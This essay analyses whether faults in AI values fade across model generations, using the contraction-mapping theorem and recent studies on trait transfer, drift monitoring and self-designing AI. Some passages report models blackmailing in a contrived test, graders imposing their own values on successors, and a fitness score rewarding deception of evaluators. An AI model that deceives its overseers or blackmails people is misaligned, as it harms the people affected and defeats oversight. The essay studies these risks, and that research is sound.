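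He also considers defining goals entirely by what the agent perceives. The set of possible perceptions stays the same when the agent's picture of the world changes, so it would provide a common space. But he finds this unsatisfactory because people care about effects on the world, and perceptions are only a proxy that an agent might manipulate. A space built from answers to prompts has a similar weakness. It may also include prompts that an early model can't understand. If a model doesn't know what an auditor is, its answers about whether it would mislead an automated auditor would reflect ignorance more than values. Adding prompts as models learn new concepts would change the metric, but the theorem uses the same metric throughout.

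Completeness is the easiest of these conditions to meet, because any metric space becomes complete when its missing limits are added, and a contraction extends to the larger space with the same k. The fixed point may then be a set of values that no real model can have exactly, although a lineage can come as close to it as one likes. There is no comparable procedure for finding a metric that separates the values people care about, or for guaranteeing that a successor with new concepts still belongs to the space. The choice of metric also determines k, so a map may be a contraction under one metric but not another.

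## A Lipschitz constant below one

For T to be a contraction, any two predecessors that go through the same training must have successors at most k times as far apart, where k is below 1. The same k must work for every pair, including pairs that barely differ and pairs no laboratory would ever build.

The condition compares the distance between two successors with the distance between their predecessors, not how far each successor lies from its own predecessor. A process that turned every model into a model at 0.5 would change most of them a great deal, but it would be a contraction with k = 0. A process that hardly changes any model can fail to be a contraction.

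### Maps that fall short

Perfect copying, T(v) = v, is the simplest way to fail the condition that k be below one. Two models 0.3 apart have successors 0.3 apart, so k is 1. Every point is a fixed point, so a lineage that begins with a fault keeps it in every generation.

The map T(v) = v + 0.1 also has k = 1. If v measures how far a model softens bad news, every model softens it slightly more than its predecessor did. Two lineages stay the same distance apart, and both move upwards without limit. The map has no fixed point because no number equals itself plus 0.1. The lecture notes from NTNU give shifts of the number line as their first example of a map without a fixed point.

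The map T(v) = v + 1/v, on the numbers from 1 upwards, is a subtler case. These numbers form a complete space, and lecture notes from the University of Queensland work out what happens to distances:

|T(x) − T(y)| = |x − y| · |1 − 1/(xy)|

For two different numbers x and y in this space, xy is greater than 1, so the multiplier is below 1 and every distance shrinks. Yet the map has no fixed point, because v = v + 1/v has no solution. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London use the same map to show that "every distance shrinks" cannot replace the condition with k. The multiplier is 0.5 for the pair 1 and 2 but about 0.9999 for the pair 100 and 101, and it approaches 1 as the numbers grow, so no single k below 1 works for every pair.

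A lineage that starts at 1 goes to 2, 2.5, 2.9 and so on, and a lineage that starts at 2 is always one generation ahead of it. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.34. After 5,000 generations both are near 100 and still rising, but they are only about 0.01 apart. Someone who compared the lineages only with each other might wrongly conclude from their growing agreement that their values were settling.

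This can't happen on a scale with end points, such as a probability from 0 to 1. *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces* (2015) states the general result that on a compact space, a map that brings every two points closer together has exactly one fixed point. (A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limits.) But a lineage may approach that point very slowly. The map T(v) = v − v²/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 shrinks every distance, and its only fixed point is 0. A lineage that starts at 1 is still at about 0.14 after ten generations and 0.019 after a hundred. If the gap had shrunk by 20% each generation, it would be below one billionth after a hundred. The two error bounds from Banach's proof don't apply, because they require a k below 1.

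### What makes successors converge

If a successor's values came only from its predecessor, and came faithfully, every difference between predecessors would survive. A k below 1 therefore needs something else in training that is the same whichever model came before. The weighted model shows this in its simplest form:

T(v) = a·v + (1 − a)·s

Here a is the weight of the predecessor, between 0 and 1, and s is the value that an outside specification calls for. When we subtract T(y) from T(x), the terms with s cancel:

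T(x) − T(y) = a(x − y)

So k = a. In the earlier example, a = 0.8 and s = 0.5, so k = 0.8. The value of s has no effect on k, so lineages converge as quickly under a bad specification as under a good one. A laboratory that liked its current model's values might want a to be close to 1, but inherited faults would then fade very slowly. With a small a, they would fade quickly, but so would everything else the first model contributed.

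The model assumes that the specification is entirely outside the lineage, but a predecessor that grades its successor's answers applies the specification in the light of its own values. To include this, replace s with s + b(v − s), where b measures how far the grader's values distort its reading. If b is 0, the grader applies the specification exactly, and if b is 1, it simply rewards its own values. The constant becomes

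k = a + (1 − a)b

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, k rises from 0.8 to 0.9. With b = 1, k is 1 no matter how small a is. If the predecessor did all the grading according to its own values, a laboratory could remove every predecessor-written text from the training data and still have no contraction. A grader that exaggerated its leanings, with b above 1, would push k above 1.

### The choice of distance

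An example with two traits shows how k depends on the metric. Let f be the amount of flattery in a model's answers, and let g be how generously it marks flattering answers when it grades its successor. A successor has

f′ = 0.5f + 2g and g′ = 0.5g

Each trait is passed on at half strength, but a generous grader also produces a more flattering successor. The matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures such a table in real models, recording how often a trait in one model appears as a different trait in the model trained on its outputs. It finds that traits often transfer to similar ones.

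Two predecessors that flatter equally but differ by 1 in g are 1 apart in ordinary straight-line distance. Their successors differ by 2 in f and 0.5 in g, so they are about 2.06 apart. The distance falls to about 2.02 in the next generation, then to 1.51, 1.002 and 0.63, and after ten generations it is 0.04. A laboratory that stopped after one or two generations would wrongly conclude that the fault was compounding.

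The reason is that after n generations the gap in f is

0.5ⁿ × (starting gap in f + 4n × starting gap in g)

The factor 4n grows, but 0.5ⁿ eventually shrinks much faster. One generation can multiply a difference by at most about 2.12. The maximum is 2.03 over two generations, 1.51 over three, 1.004 over four and 0.63 over five. Applying T five times is therefore a contraction, even though T itself is not.

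A contraction over five rounds is enough to give T a unique fixed point. *Metric spaces*, a set of lecture notes, states that if some number of repetitions of T forms a contraction on a complete space, then T has exactly one fixed point. Let v* be the fixed point of the five rounds. Running five rounds from T(v*) gives the same result as running five rounds from v* and then applying T, which is T(v*). So T(v*) is also a fixed point of the five rounds, and since they have only one, T(v*) = v*. Lineages also converge to v* from every starting point.

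T is a contraction in a single round under a different metric, where the distance between two models is the gap in f plus 8 times the gap in g. After one generation, the gap in f is at most half its old size plus 2 times the old gap in g, and 8 times the new gap in g is at most 4 times the old gap in g. The new distance is therefore at most 0.5 times the old gap in f plus 6 times the old gap in g. Since 6 is 0.75 × 8, this is at most 0.75 times the old distance, so k = 0.75. The weighting is reasonable, because a fault in grading does most of its damage later. But the number 8 was found by working backwards from T, so the metric is weak evidence about T.

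In 1959, the Polish mathematician Czesław Bessaga published a theorem that shows how weak it is to claim that a map has a Lipschitz constant below one without specifying the metric. *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (2017) states the theorem this way: if T, and T repeated any number of times, has exactly one fixed point, then for any k between 0 and 1 there is a complete metric under which T is a contraction with constant k. The condition doesn't involve distances or convergence.

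Suppose every generation doubles a fault, so that T(v) = 2v. However many times T is repeated, 0 is the only fixed point. Let the distance between x and y be |1/x − 1/y|, with 1/0 taken as 0. This relabels each point x of the number line as 1/x, so the space is complete. Doubling x and y halves 1/x and 1/y, so T is a contraction with k = 0.5. The lineage 1, 2, 4, 8, ... converges to 0 under this metric, where a fault of one million is at distance 0.000001 from no fault. Every condition of Banach's theorem holds, but the conclusion is useless because the fault still doubles every generation.

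In 1967 Philip Meyers proved a version that rules out such relabelling, because the same sequences must converge under the new metric as under the original. But his theorem assumes that applying T repeatedly leads to the fixed point from every start, and shrinks some region around the fixed point to that point. Someone who already knew this would learn little from the contraction. So a claim that successor training is a contraction means something only if its author has chosen the metric on other grounds, such as how much harm a given difference in values would do.

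### Experiments on the predecessor's influence

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model's traits can reach another through training data that has no visible connection with those traits, and named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the same procedure. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. Then they asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

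The word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of the original model's answers. After training on the numbers, the figure reached 50.4% in the best run with the model's standard system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), but it was 12.9% when the model was tested without that prompt. The effect also depended on LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves a model's weights alone and learns a limited set of additions to them. It was weak when the additions were very small or very large, and it disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that researchers can't tell from such experiments whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal.

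Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran the process for ten generations. They trained a teacher to prefer owls and had it produce 30,000 number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed the filter, and repeated the step with each student as the next teacher. On 20 test questions about animals, the first teachers mentioned owls every time. Across three lineages, the rate fell from 55.6% in the first generation to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

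Fresh copies of the original model play the role of s in the weighted model, since each generation starts again from the same place. But the multiplier, measured as the average share of the owl rate that survived each step, rose from 0.86 over generations one to five to 0.93 over generations five to ten. A measure taken from the models' internal activity fell more slowly, with shares of 0.955 and then 0.985. If the shares keep rising towards 1, the trait may fade for ever without any single k below 1 describing the process, as with v − v²/2. If the trait instead stops fading at some level above zero, the owl lineages and an untouched lineage end in different places, which cannot happen under a contraction. Vo and colleagues say that ten generations are too few to distinguish these outcomes. They also chose two of the three lineages because their teachers' outputs passed the filter at high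 rates, so the numbers apply to those lineages, not to typical ones.

Restarting from the original model seems to matter a great deal. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' ordinary text. When each round began from the original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed a clear increase in the trait. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 rounds at roughly constant strength.

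Roe and colleagues got a different result from preference training, the feedback stage that uses pairs of answers. In each round, they marked the latest model's answers as better and the original model's as worse, then carried the model's weights over to the next round. Traits grew in many runs, sometimes to an extreme. An original model compared with itself would have almost nothing to learn, so it lies near a fixed point. A contraction would have drawn the other models towards that point. The growth mostly vanished when each round restarted from the original model.

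Research suggests that a model's stances depend more on the example answers it is trained on than on the preference training that usually follows. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on one of two public collections of example answers. They asked 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. On immigration, a small Llama model trained on WildChat, which consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became 38 percentage points more neutral. The same model trained on the synthetic Alpaca collection became 1 point more neutral and 15 points more supportive. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, so the models took on the leanings of their data. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5.

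Preference training on standard data then changed these stances only slightly. The preferred and rejected answers in that data differed mostly in style and gave little reason to change sides. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs that took opposite sides, one training algorithm left the stances almost unchanged, while another raised support for immigration by 53 points. How much a grader's values affect the successor therefore depends on training details unrelated to the grader. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) similarly found that Gemini models that had learned only from text and example answers scored much like the finished products on safety tests.

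*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, comes closer to the comparison that defines k. The team trained one base model, Gemini 3 Flash, on answers to the same 10,000 prompts from different teachers: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1, and the mixture of models behind an open dataset. They tested for a tendency to doubt that the year was 2026 and for willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. On both, students of higher-scoring teachers tended to score higher. Students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often. Raising every student's score by the same amount would leave the differences between students unchanged, so the extra blackmail doesn't show that k is above 1. Distress after repeated criticism hardly depended on the teacher, so k for this trait would be near zero across these teachers.

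The team also mixed answers from Gemini and the open dataset in varying proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, much as the weighted model would predict if a were that share. Blackmail did not follow this pattern, and using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all requests that one of the models had refused, was enough to increase it. The proportion of training data that a predecessor wrote can therefore be a very poor estimate of a.

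### Estimating k

Following the definition of k, an experimenter could measure the distance between two predecessors' values, train a successor from each with the same recipe, and measure the distance between the successors' values. The second distance divided by the first is an estimate of k for that pair.

The ratio for one pair of models gives only a lower bound on k, because k must be at least as large as the ratio for every pair. A ratio of 0.4 shows that k is at least 0.4, but some other pair may have a ratio of 0.9 or 3. In the flattery example, two models that differ only in f give a ratio of 0.5, and two that differ only in g give 2.06. One reliable ratio above 1 is enough to refute contraction under the chosen metric, but no number of ratios below 1 proves it. Researchers have instead derived k mathematically for some retraining procedures much simpler than a laboratory's.

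König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, come closest to carrying out the experiment. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering its internal activity while it wrote, collected its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student on the answers that were usable. They did the same with an unaltered teacher. The difference between the two students, divided by the difference between the two teachers, is the ratio. A judge model scored all of them on 100 harmful requests. The results for the model Qwen2.5 were:

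| Alteration of teacher | Teacher complies | Student complies | Ratio, against the unaltered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | – |
| Weakest | 5% | 7% | 1.00 |
| Weak | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Medium | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

For Llama-2, the ratios under the two strongest alterations were 0.25 and 0.32. König and colleagues discount the ratio of 1.00 because it comes from a difference of one answer in a hundred for each model. Small faults are generally the hardest to measure, and they are also the ones people most want to know about.

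The ratios in the table all compare an altered teacher with the unaltered one, but the definition of k covers every pair of teachers. Between the strong and strongest alterations, the teachers differ by 9 points and the students by 19, a ratio of about 2.1, which is too high for a contraction. With only 100 requests, the teachers' difference could easily be off by several points, so the true ratio may be below 1. The ratio also depends on the scale. Teachers that comply 83% and 92% of the time are both near the 100% ceiling, which compresses differences in percentage points. If we measure distance by the logarithm of the odds of complying, the gap is about 0.86 for the teachers and 0.77 for the students, and the ratio falls to 0.90, which is compatible with contraction.

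No k works when a test can't tell two predecessors apart but can tell their successors apart, and such hidden differences also occur in practice. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. The filter passed most of the number sequences from six of them but rejected about 98% of those from the other two. The trait died out in a lineage from a teacher that answered the number task mostly in words, although it survived in the three lineages described above.

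Chance also affects the results, so a laboratory would need to train several successors from each predecessor and check that the groups differ more from each other than they do internally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies this kind of check to the measurements. It compares two samples of the same model's answers, which should show no difference, and creates changes of known strength by training models on medical advice with a varying share of harmful answers. The method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. But one model that reasoned before answering behaved like a model trained on sound advice until more than three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model changed steadily as the share rose. Successors tested only with reasoning on could therefore look much more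 alike than they are.

No one appears to have published such an estimate for a full round of successor training, in which a new model is trained from scratch, using a distance that covers more than a few traits. König and colleagues measured one trait over one round in small models, with teachers whose values they had altered only temporarily. Their students were also copies of the teachers' base model, whereas a new generation may share no weights with the old one.

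## The same training process in every generation

Banach's theorem assumes that the same map T is applied at every step, but laboratories change the training process between generations. They replace the training data, adopt new methods, build larger models and rewrite the specification. The overseers change too, as AI systems take over more of the research.

To allow the training process to differ between generations, let T₁ be the process that turns the first model into the second, T₂ the process that turns the second into the third, and so on. Each map has its own Lipschitz constant, k₁, k₂ and so on, under the same metric. The first model has values v₀, the second has v₁ = T₁(v₀), and the third has v₂ = T₂(v₁).

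### Multiplying the constants

Suppose a second lineage starts at w₀ and goes through the same processes in the same order. The first process leaves the two lineages at most k₁ times as far apart as they began. The second leaves them at most k₂ times as far apart as that. After n generations,

d(vₙ, wₙ) ≤ k₁ × k₂ × ... × kₙ × d(v₀, w₀)

If all the constants equal k, the product is kⁿ, as before. Inherited differences fade whenever the product goes to zero, so they can still fade if an occasional constant is above 1, provided there are enough small ones. But a single bad generation can undo the effect of several good ones. Five generations with k = 0.8 reduce a difference to 0.328 of its original size, and one generation with k = 3 can bring it back to 0.98. If this happened in every six generations, inherited differences would hardly fade.

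The product is only an upper limit on the difference, since each constant describes the worst case for its generation.

Even if every constant is below 1, the difference may not shrink to zero. If the constants are 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, their product never falls below 1/2, so half of the difference can remain forever even though every generation shrinks it. In the weighted model, where k equals the predecessor's weight in training, this could happen if each generation relied more heavily on its predecessor than the last one did.

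The constants must also come from the same metric. The earlier flattery example, with f′ = 0.5f + 2g and g′ = 0.5g, is a contraction with k = 0.75 if the distance gives a weight of 8 to g, the generosity in grading. Now take a second recipe in which the flattery in a model's own writing teaches its successor to grade generously:

f′ = 0.5f and g′ = 2f + 0.5g

This is also a contraction with k = 0.75, but under a distance that gives f a weight of 8. Suppose a laboratory alternates the two recipes, and two lineages start 1 apart in g and equal in f. After the first recipe, the gaps are 2 in f and 0.5 in g. After the second, they are 1 in f and 4.25 in g. Two generations later, they are 4.5 in f and about 19 in g. A laboratory could test each recipe separately over many generations, find that faults always die out, and still make a fault grow by alternating the recipes.

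### A fixed point that moves

Even when every constant is 0.8, so that all lineages approach one another, a lineage may never converge. In the weighted model, T(v) = 0.8v + 0.2s, if the specification s switches between 0 and 1 from one generation to the next, every lineage ends up alternating between values near 0.44 and 0.56. The space is complete and every map is a contraction, but Banach's proof fails at its first step, which requires v₁ and v₂ to come from applying the same map to v₀ and v₁. Here they come from different maps.

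A weaker result survives. Each map Tₙ has its own fixed point, pₙ. Suppose that no constant is larger than k, which is below 1, and that the fixed point moves by at most δ from one generation to the next. Let eₙ be the distance from the model vₙ to pₙ₊₁, the fixed point of the process that will train its successor. Since Tₙ leaves pₙ where it is,

d(vₙ, pₙ) = d(Tₙ(vₙ₋₁), Tₙ(pₙ)) ≤ k · d(vₙ₋₁, pₙ) = k · eₙ₋₁

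The fixed point then moves by at most δ, so the triangle inequality gives

eₙ ≤ k · eₙ₋₁ + δ

Applying this n times gives

eₙ ≤ kⁿ · e₀ + δ(1 + k + k² + ... + kⁿ⁻¹)

The first term tends to zero, and the sum in brackets is always less than 1/(1 − k). In the long run, the lineage therefore stays within δ/(1 − k) of the moving fixed point. With k = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, that distance is 0.25.

The bound is exact if the specification in the weighted model rises by 0.05 every generation. The lineage then trails the new specification by 0.25 before each round of training and by 0.2 afterwards. After twenty generations the specification has moved by 1, and the lineage has followed it. The result limits how far a lineage lags behind its fixed point, but not how far both move. The lag grows quickly as k approaches 1. With δ still at 0.05, it can reach 1 when k is 0.95 and 5 when k is 0.99.

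An error of bounded size in each generation obeys the same formula. Suppose the process is always T, with fixed point v*, but each successor lands up to δ away from where T would put it, perhaps because of random numbers in training or a mistake in the data. Then

d(vₙ, v*) ≤ d(vₙ, T(vₙ₋₁)) + d(T(vₙ₋₁), T(v*)) ≤ δ + k · d(vₙ₋₁, v*)

and the lineage ends within δ/(1 − k) of v*. A change in the process can count as an error of this kind. If every Tₙ sends each model to within δ of where T would send it, the bound holds even if the individual maps Tₙ are not contractions.

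The worst case occurs only if every error pushes in the same direction. If errors with a typical size of 0.05 are independent and equally likely to go either way, a lineage with k = 0.8 typically ends about 0.08 from v*, a third of the 0.25 bound. A consistent bias, such as the one in Pope's filtering example, could produce the full 0.25. With perfect copying, where k = 1, there is no bound, and twenty errors of 0.05 in the same direction add up to 1.

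### How much the process changes

Using the formula for a real laboratory would require an estimate of δ, and no one appears to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared several generations of the same model families. For each, they took a base model, which has learned only from text, and the version that its developer then trained to follow instructions. They measured how far each one's average answers lay from the human average. The results for Meta's Llama family were:

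| Model | Base version to human average | Tuned version to human average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.02 | 3.84 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.26 | 4.87 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.70 | 7.74 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.35 | 0.87 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.89 | 6.18 | 1.29 |

(The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that later tuning constrains a model's values more and more strongly. The last column rises from 0.16 to 6.03, but it shows the difference between a model's distances from the human average before and after tuning, not how far tuning moved the model. A model that moved halfway round a circle centred on the human average would score 0.

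The paper also reports angles, which help show how much this matters. If they are all measured from the same axis and on the same side of it, tuning moved Llama 3.2 3B by about 6.1, as far as it moved Llama 3.1 8B. The distances also come from a two-dimensional version of the ten-dimensional space of values, made with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but does not keep distances to scale.

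The comparison isn't quite fair either, because the models differ in size as well as generation. Alibaba's Qwen family allows a closer match. Across four generations, the differences were 0.11, 0.52, 0.38 and 3.82 for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and 0.81, 2.24, 3.48 and 1.43 for those with 14 billion. Both ended higher than they started, but neither rose steadily. Prompting also had an effect. When the tuned Llama 2 7B was asked to reason step by step, its distance from the human average changed by 1.65, about nine times the difference that tuning made.

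Even a perfect version of this measurement would not give δ, because it compares two stages in the making of one model. Two recipes could move their base models by very different amounts and still have the same fixed point. Zhang and colleagues' figures for successive releases are a little closer to what the formula needs. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were 3.88, 6.72 and 4.83 from the human average. By the triangle inequality, the model must have moved at least 2.8 and then at least 1.9 on the flattened map. These three releases show no sign of settling, though distortion in the map could account for some of the movement.

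### Drift from the first model

Checking each model only against the one before it can miss slow drift. If a laboratory accepts any change of up to 0.05, a lineage can pass twenty checks and end up 1 away from where it began. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) therefore measure drift from the first model in *SAHOO*, a framework for monitoring AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. They add that noisy changes between neighbouring cycles could otherwise hide a long-term trend.

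The paper tested the framework on Qwen3-8B with 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. In each cycle, the model answered a task and the framework scored the answer for quality, compliance with a list of constraints, and drift. The framework then used the scores to write a prompt asking for a better answer. The paper calls the result an improved model but describes no retraining, so the experiment is closer to revising an answer up to twenty times than to training twenty successors.

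The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and combines changes in meaning, the spread of the outputs, layout and vocabulary. It averaged 0.335, below the warning threshold of 0.44 that Sahoo and colleagues had set using 18 trial tasks. It rose at first and levelled off within three to five cycles. Quality improved by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% on the truthfulness questions. All 170 constraint violations also occurred on the truthfulness questions, and more than half were fabrications.

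A contraction would make drift from the first model level off, because the steps of a lineage add up to at most 1/(1 − k) times the first step. But drift would also look flat if a lineage circled its starting point at a constant distance. The score is also hard to interpret, because a longer answer or a new layout raises it without any change in values. On the scale for meaning, two unrelated texts score only about 0.5, so the whole index's average of 0.335 is not obviously small.

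The paper gives conflicting figures for convergence. It reports that 27.5% of tasks converged and also that 173 of 189 (91.5%) did. In both cases, a task counts as converged if its quality score changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, so drift could still continue.

An appendix describes a "contractive regime" in which drift settles at Lμ/(1 − L), where μ is the average gain in quality per cycle. This resembles the bound for a moving fixed point, with gains in quality in place of movements of the fixed point, but L is defined as the most that drift can change per unit change in quality, which is a different quantity from k. The regime requires L to be below 1, and the results give little support for that. Quality rose by an average of 0.088 while drift reached 0.335. If L were below 1, the rises and falls in quality would have to add up to more than 0.335, nearly four times the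 net gain.

Measuring from the first model also makes that model the standard. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if it was misaligned, their index measures distance from the wrong values. A deliberate correction would then count as drift.

### Choosing among several successors

Laboratories can train several candidates and keep the one they prefer, and the outcome depends on who chooses. The earlier map T(v) = 0.8v + 0.1 has its fixed point at 0.5. Suppose that chance in training always produces two candidates, one 0.3 above T(v) and one 0.3 below. If the predecessor picks the higher candidate when its own value is above 0.5 and the lower one otherwise, the process is no longer a contraction. Predecessors at 0.499 and 0.501 have successors at about 0.2 and 0.8, which are about 300 times as far apart as the predecessors were. Over later generations, the first lineage converges to −1 and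 the second to 2.

Both end points are 1.5 from the original fixed point, the largest distance that δ/(1 − k) allows for errors of 0.3. Errors that could have cancelled out all push the same way because of the predecessor's preference. If an outside judge always picked the candidate closer to 0.5, the process would still not be a contraction, because the choice would flip as v passed 0.5. But every lineage would end up within 0.3 of 0.5 and stay there.

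When several lineages compete, a model's place in the next generation also depends on how well its rivals do. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adapts the mathematics of natural selection to this case. He represents every possible AI program as a point on an endlessly branching tree. People do not control the probabilities with which each program designs its successors, but they do control how much computing power those successors get. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness.

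A model's high fitness does not guarantee that its line will succeed in the long run. Suppose model A has fitness 2 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while model B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. If they start with equal computing power, A's line has twice as much as B's after one generation, but after ten, B's line has about 95% of the total. Harris measures this long-run growth with the "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants grows per generation. It is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. The exponent can never be higher for a descendant than for its ancestor, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. A laboratory that kept only the fittest model in each generation would have chosen A at the start and lost B's line.

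Harris shows that fitness need not rise from one generation to the next, or even converge. If every program designs a slightly worse one, fitness can fall towards zero. He proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which only produces further copies. Locked copies preserve the best programs found so far, and people then give those copies a growing share of the computing power.

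This convergence does not come from contraction, because locked copying preserves every difference between two programs, which means k = 1. The convergence is in a fitness score, so two programs with equal fitness and very different values could both survive indefinitely. Harris also gives a case in which average fitness converges but the population never settles on any one program.

The score people use therefore matters a great deal. Harris considers a fitness that is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving the evaluators. If some programs can come close to the maximum on both at once, then both rise to their maximum under the same two conditions. He suggests choosing successors by automated tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people, though models could still exploit flaws in the tests. A deceptive model might well communicate with other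 AI systems and change how it designs successors in response to what people do, but Harris's model includes neither possibility.

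## Goertzel's two arguments from contraction to stable goals

Ben Goertzel has twice used the contraction theorem to argue that AI systems could keep their goals while they redesign themselves or build successors, first in a 2013 blog post, *Quasi-Mathematical Speculations on Contraction Maps and Hypothetical Friendly Super-AIs*, and then in his December 2024 paper on metagoals. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. The post deals with AGIs that create other AGIs, and the paper with one AGI that rewrites its own code and perhaps rebuilds its hardware. The mathematics is the same if each rewriting counts as a generation.

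### The goal of building an AI

In the 2013 post, Goertzel asks when an AGI could be reasonably confident that the systems it creates will respect the goals it made them for. He starts with any goal G, such as curing diseases, and defines agi(G, C) as the goal of creating an AGI that can adequately figure out how to achieve G with resources C. Since agi turns one goal into another, it can be applied repeatedly. Applying it twice gives the goal of creating an AGI that can figure out how to create an AGI that can figure out how to cure diseases.

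His main premise is that for any two goals G and H, generally speaking,

d(agi(G, C), agi(H, C)) < k · d(G, H)

Goertzel argues that AGI systems generalise well, so a moderate change in the goal should require a smaller change in the system. He concludes that the map agi is a contraction.

The inequality alone does not show that agi is a contraction, because a map that doubles every distance also satisfies it, with k = 3. Only the stated reason suggests that k is below 1, but it compares a change in an AI system with a change in a goal, whereas agi maps goals to goals. Even if each change produced a smaller one, the ratio of the second change to the first could still come arbitrarily close to 1, as it does for the map v + 1/v.

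Whether agi is a contraction depends on the metric. Suppose goals are sentences and the metric is again the number of single-symbol edits. Applying agi puts the same words around any two goals, so the distance between them stays the same and k is 1. For agi to be a contraction, the metric must give less weight to differences deeper in the sentence. If each extra layer halves the weight, k is 1/2.

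With that metric, and with endlessly nested goals added to make the space complete, the theorem does apply. The fixed point G* is the goal of creating an AGI that can figure out how to achieve G*. It is an endless nest of AGIs creating AGIs, and it does not include curing diseases. A lineage that began with the goal of making paperclips would converge to the same G*, because the difference between paperclips and cures shrinks to 1/1024 of its original size after ten layers. Goertzel remarks that G* probably isn't a very interesting goal, apart from its novelty.

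He therefore adds a second goal, I, which stays constant, so that agi(G, I, C) is the goal of creating an AGI that can figure out how to achieve both G and I. If this map is a contraction in G, its fixed point G* is the goal of creating an AGI that can achieve both I and G*. This goal has some content because I appears in every layer, but the influence of the original G still fades away. I has the same role as the outside specification in the weighted model, which determines where every lineage ends up.

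The repair works only if something outside the lineage supplies I anew to each generation. If each AGI instead passes I to the next, the full map takes the pair (G, I) to (agi(G, I, C), I). Two lineages with different versions of I stay just as far apart in I, so the full map is not a contraction. An AGI that slightly misread I would pass the error on to all its descendants. So the argument assumes that one goal survives intact, which is most of what it was supposed to explain. Also, an AGI that can figure out how to achieve I might not try to.

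Goertzel writes that a lineage will converge if it starts with a goal close enough to G*. If the map were a contraction, lineages would converge from every starting point and this condition would be unnecessary. It would matter if the map shrank distances only near G*. He also requires the first system to be smart enough to solve its problem "reasonably well", but doesn't say how well that is. The earlier bound for imperfect successors gives a partial answer, though it assumes a value for k. If k is 0.5 and each AGI misses its intended successor by at most 0.1, the lineage ends up within 0.2 of G*.

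Goertzel calls this line of thought "totally speculative", says he has omitted the details because he hasn't figured them out, and describes the result as "more like philosophy/poetry using the language of math, rather than real math". One reader commented that programs that create programs seemed likely to be extremely sensitive to small changes, and that a goal written in a formal language might change its meaning if the next system interpreted it in a different context.

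### Shrinking steps in the 2024 paper

In the 2024 paper, Goertzel gives the AGI a metagoal, a goal about how to manage its other goals. He prefers this to making part of the code unchangeable, because he expects a partly adaptable system to find ways around its fixed parts. He also doubts that other AIs could monitor the system unless they had suitable motives themselves.

In the simplest version, the metagoal requires each change in the system's goals to be smaller than the last by a factor c, which is below 1. If Gₙ stands for the goals after n intervals,

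d(Gₙ₊₁, Gₙ) < c · d(Gₙ, Gₙ₋₁)

He infers from this that the whole process is a contraction on average, so that two systems in different states come closer together in expectation. He concludes that the process has a unique stable distribution and that the system converges to it from any starting point.

Goertzel mistakenly assumes that the metagoal shrinks the difference between two systems with different goals. It applies only to the successive goals of a single system. Suppose that the goals of two systems both change by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 and so on. One starts at 0 and approaches 1, while the other starts at 3 and approaches 4. Both satisfy the metagoal (with c = 0.6, say) and both settle, but they are always 3 apart.

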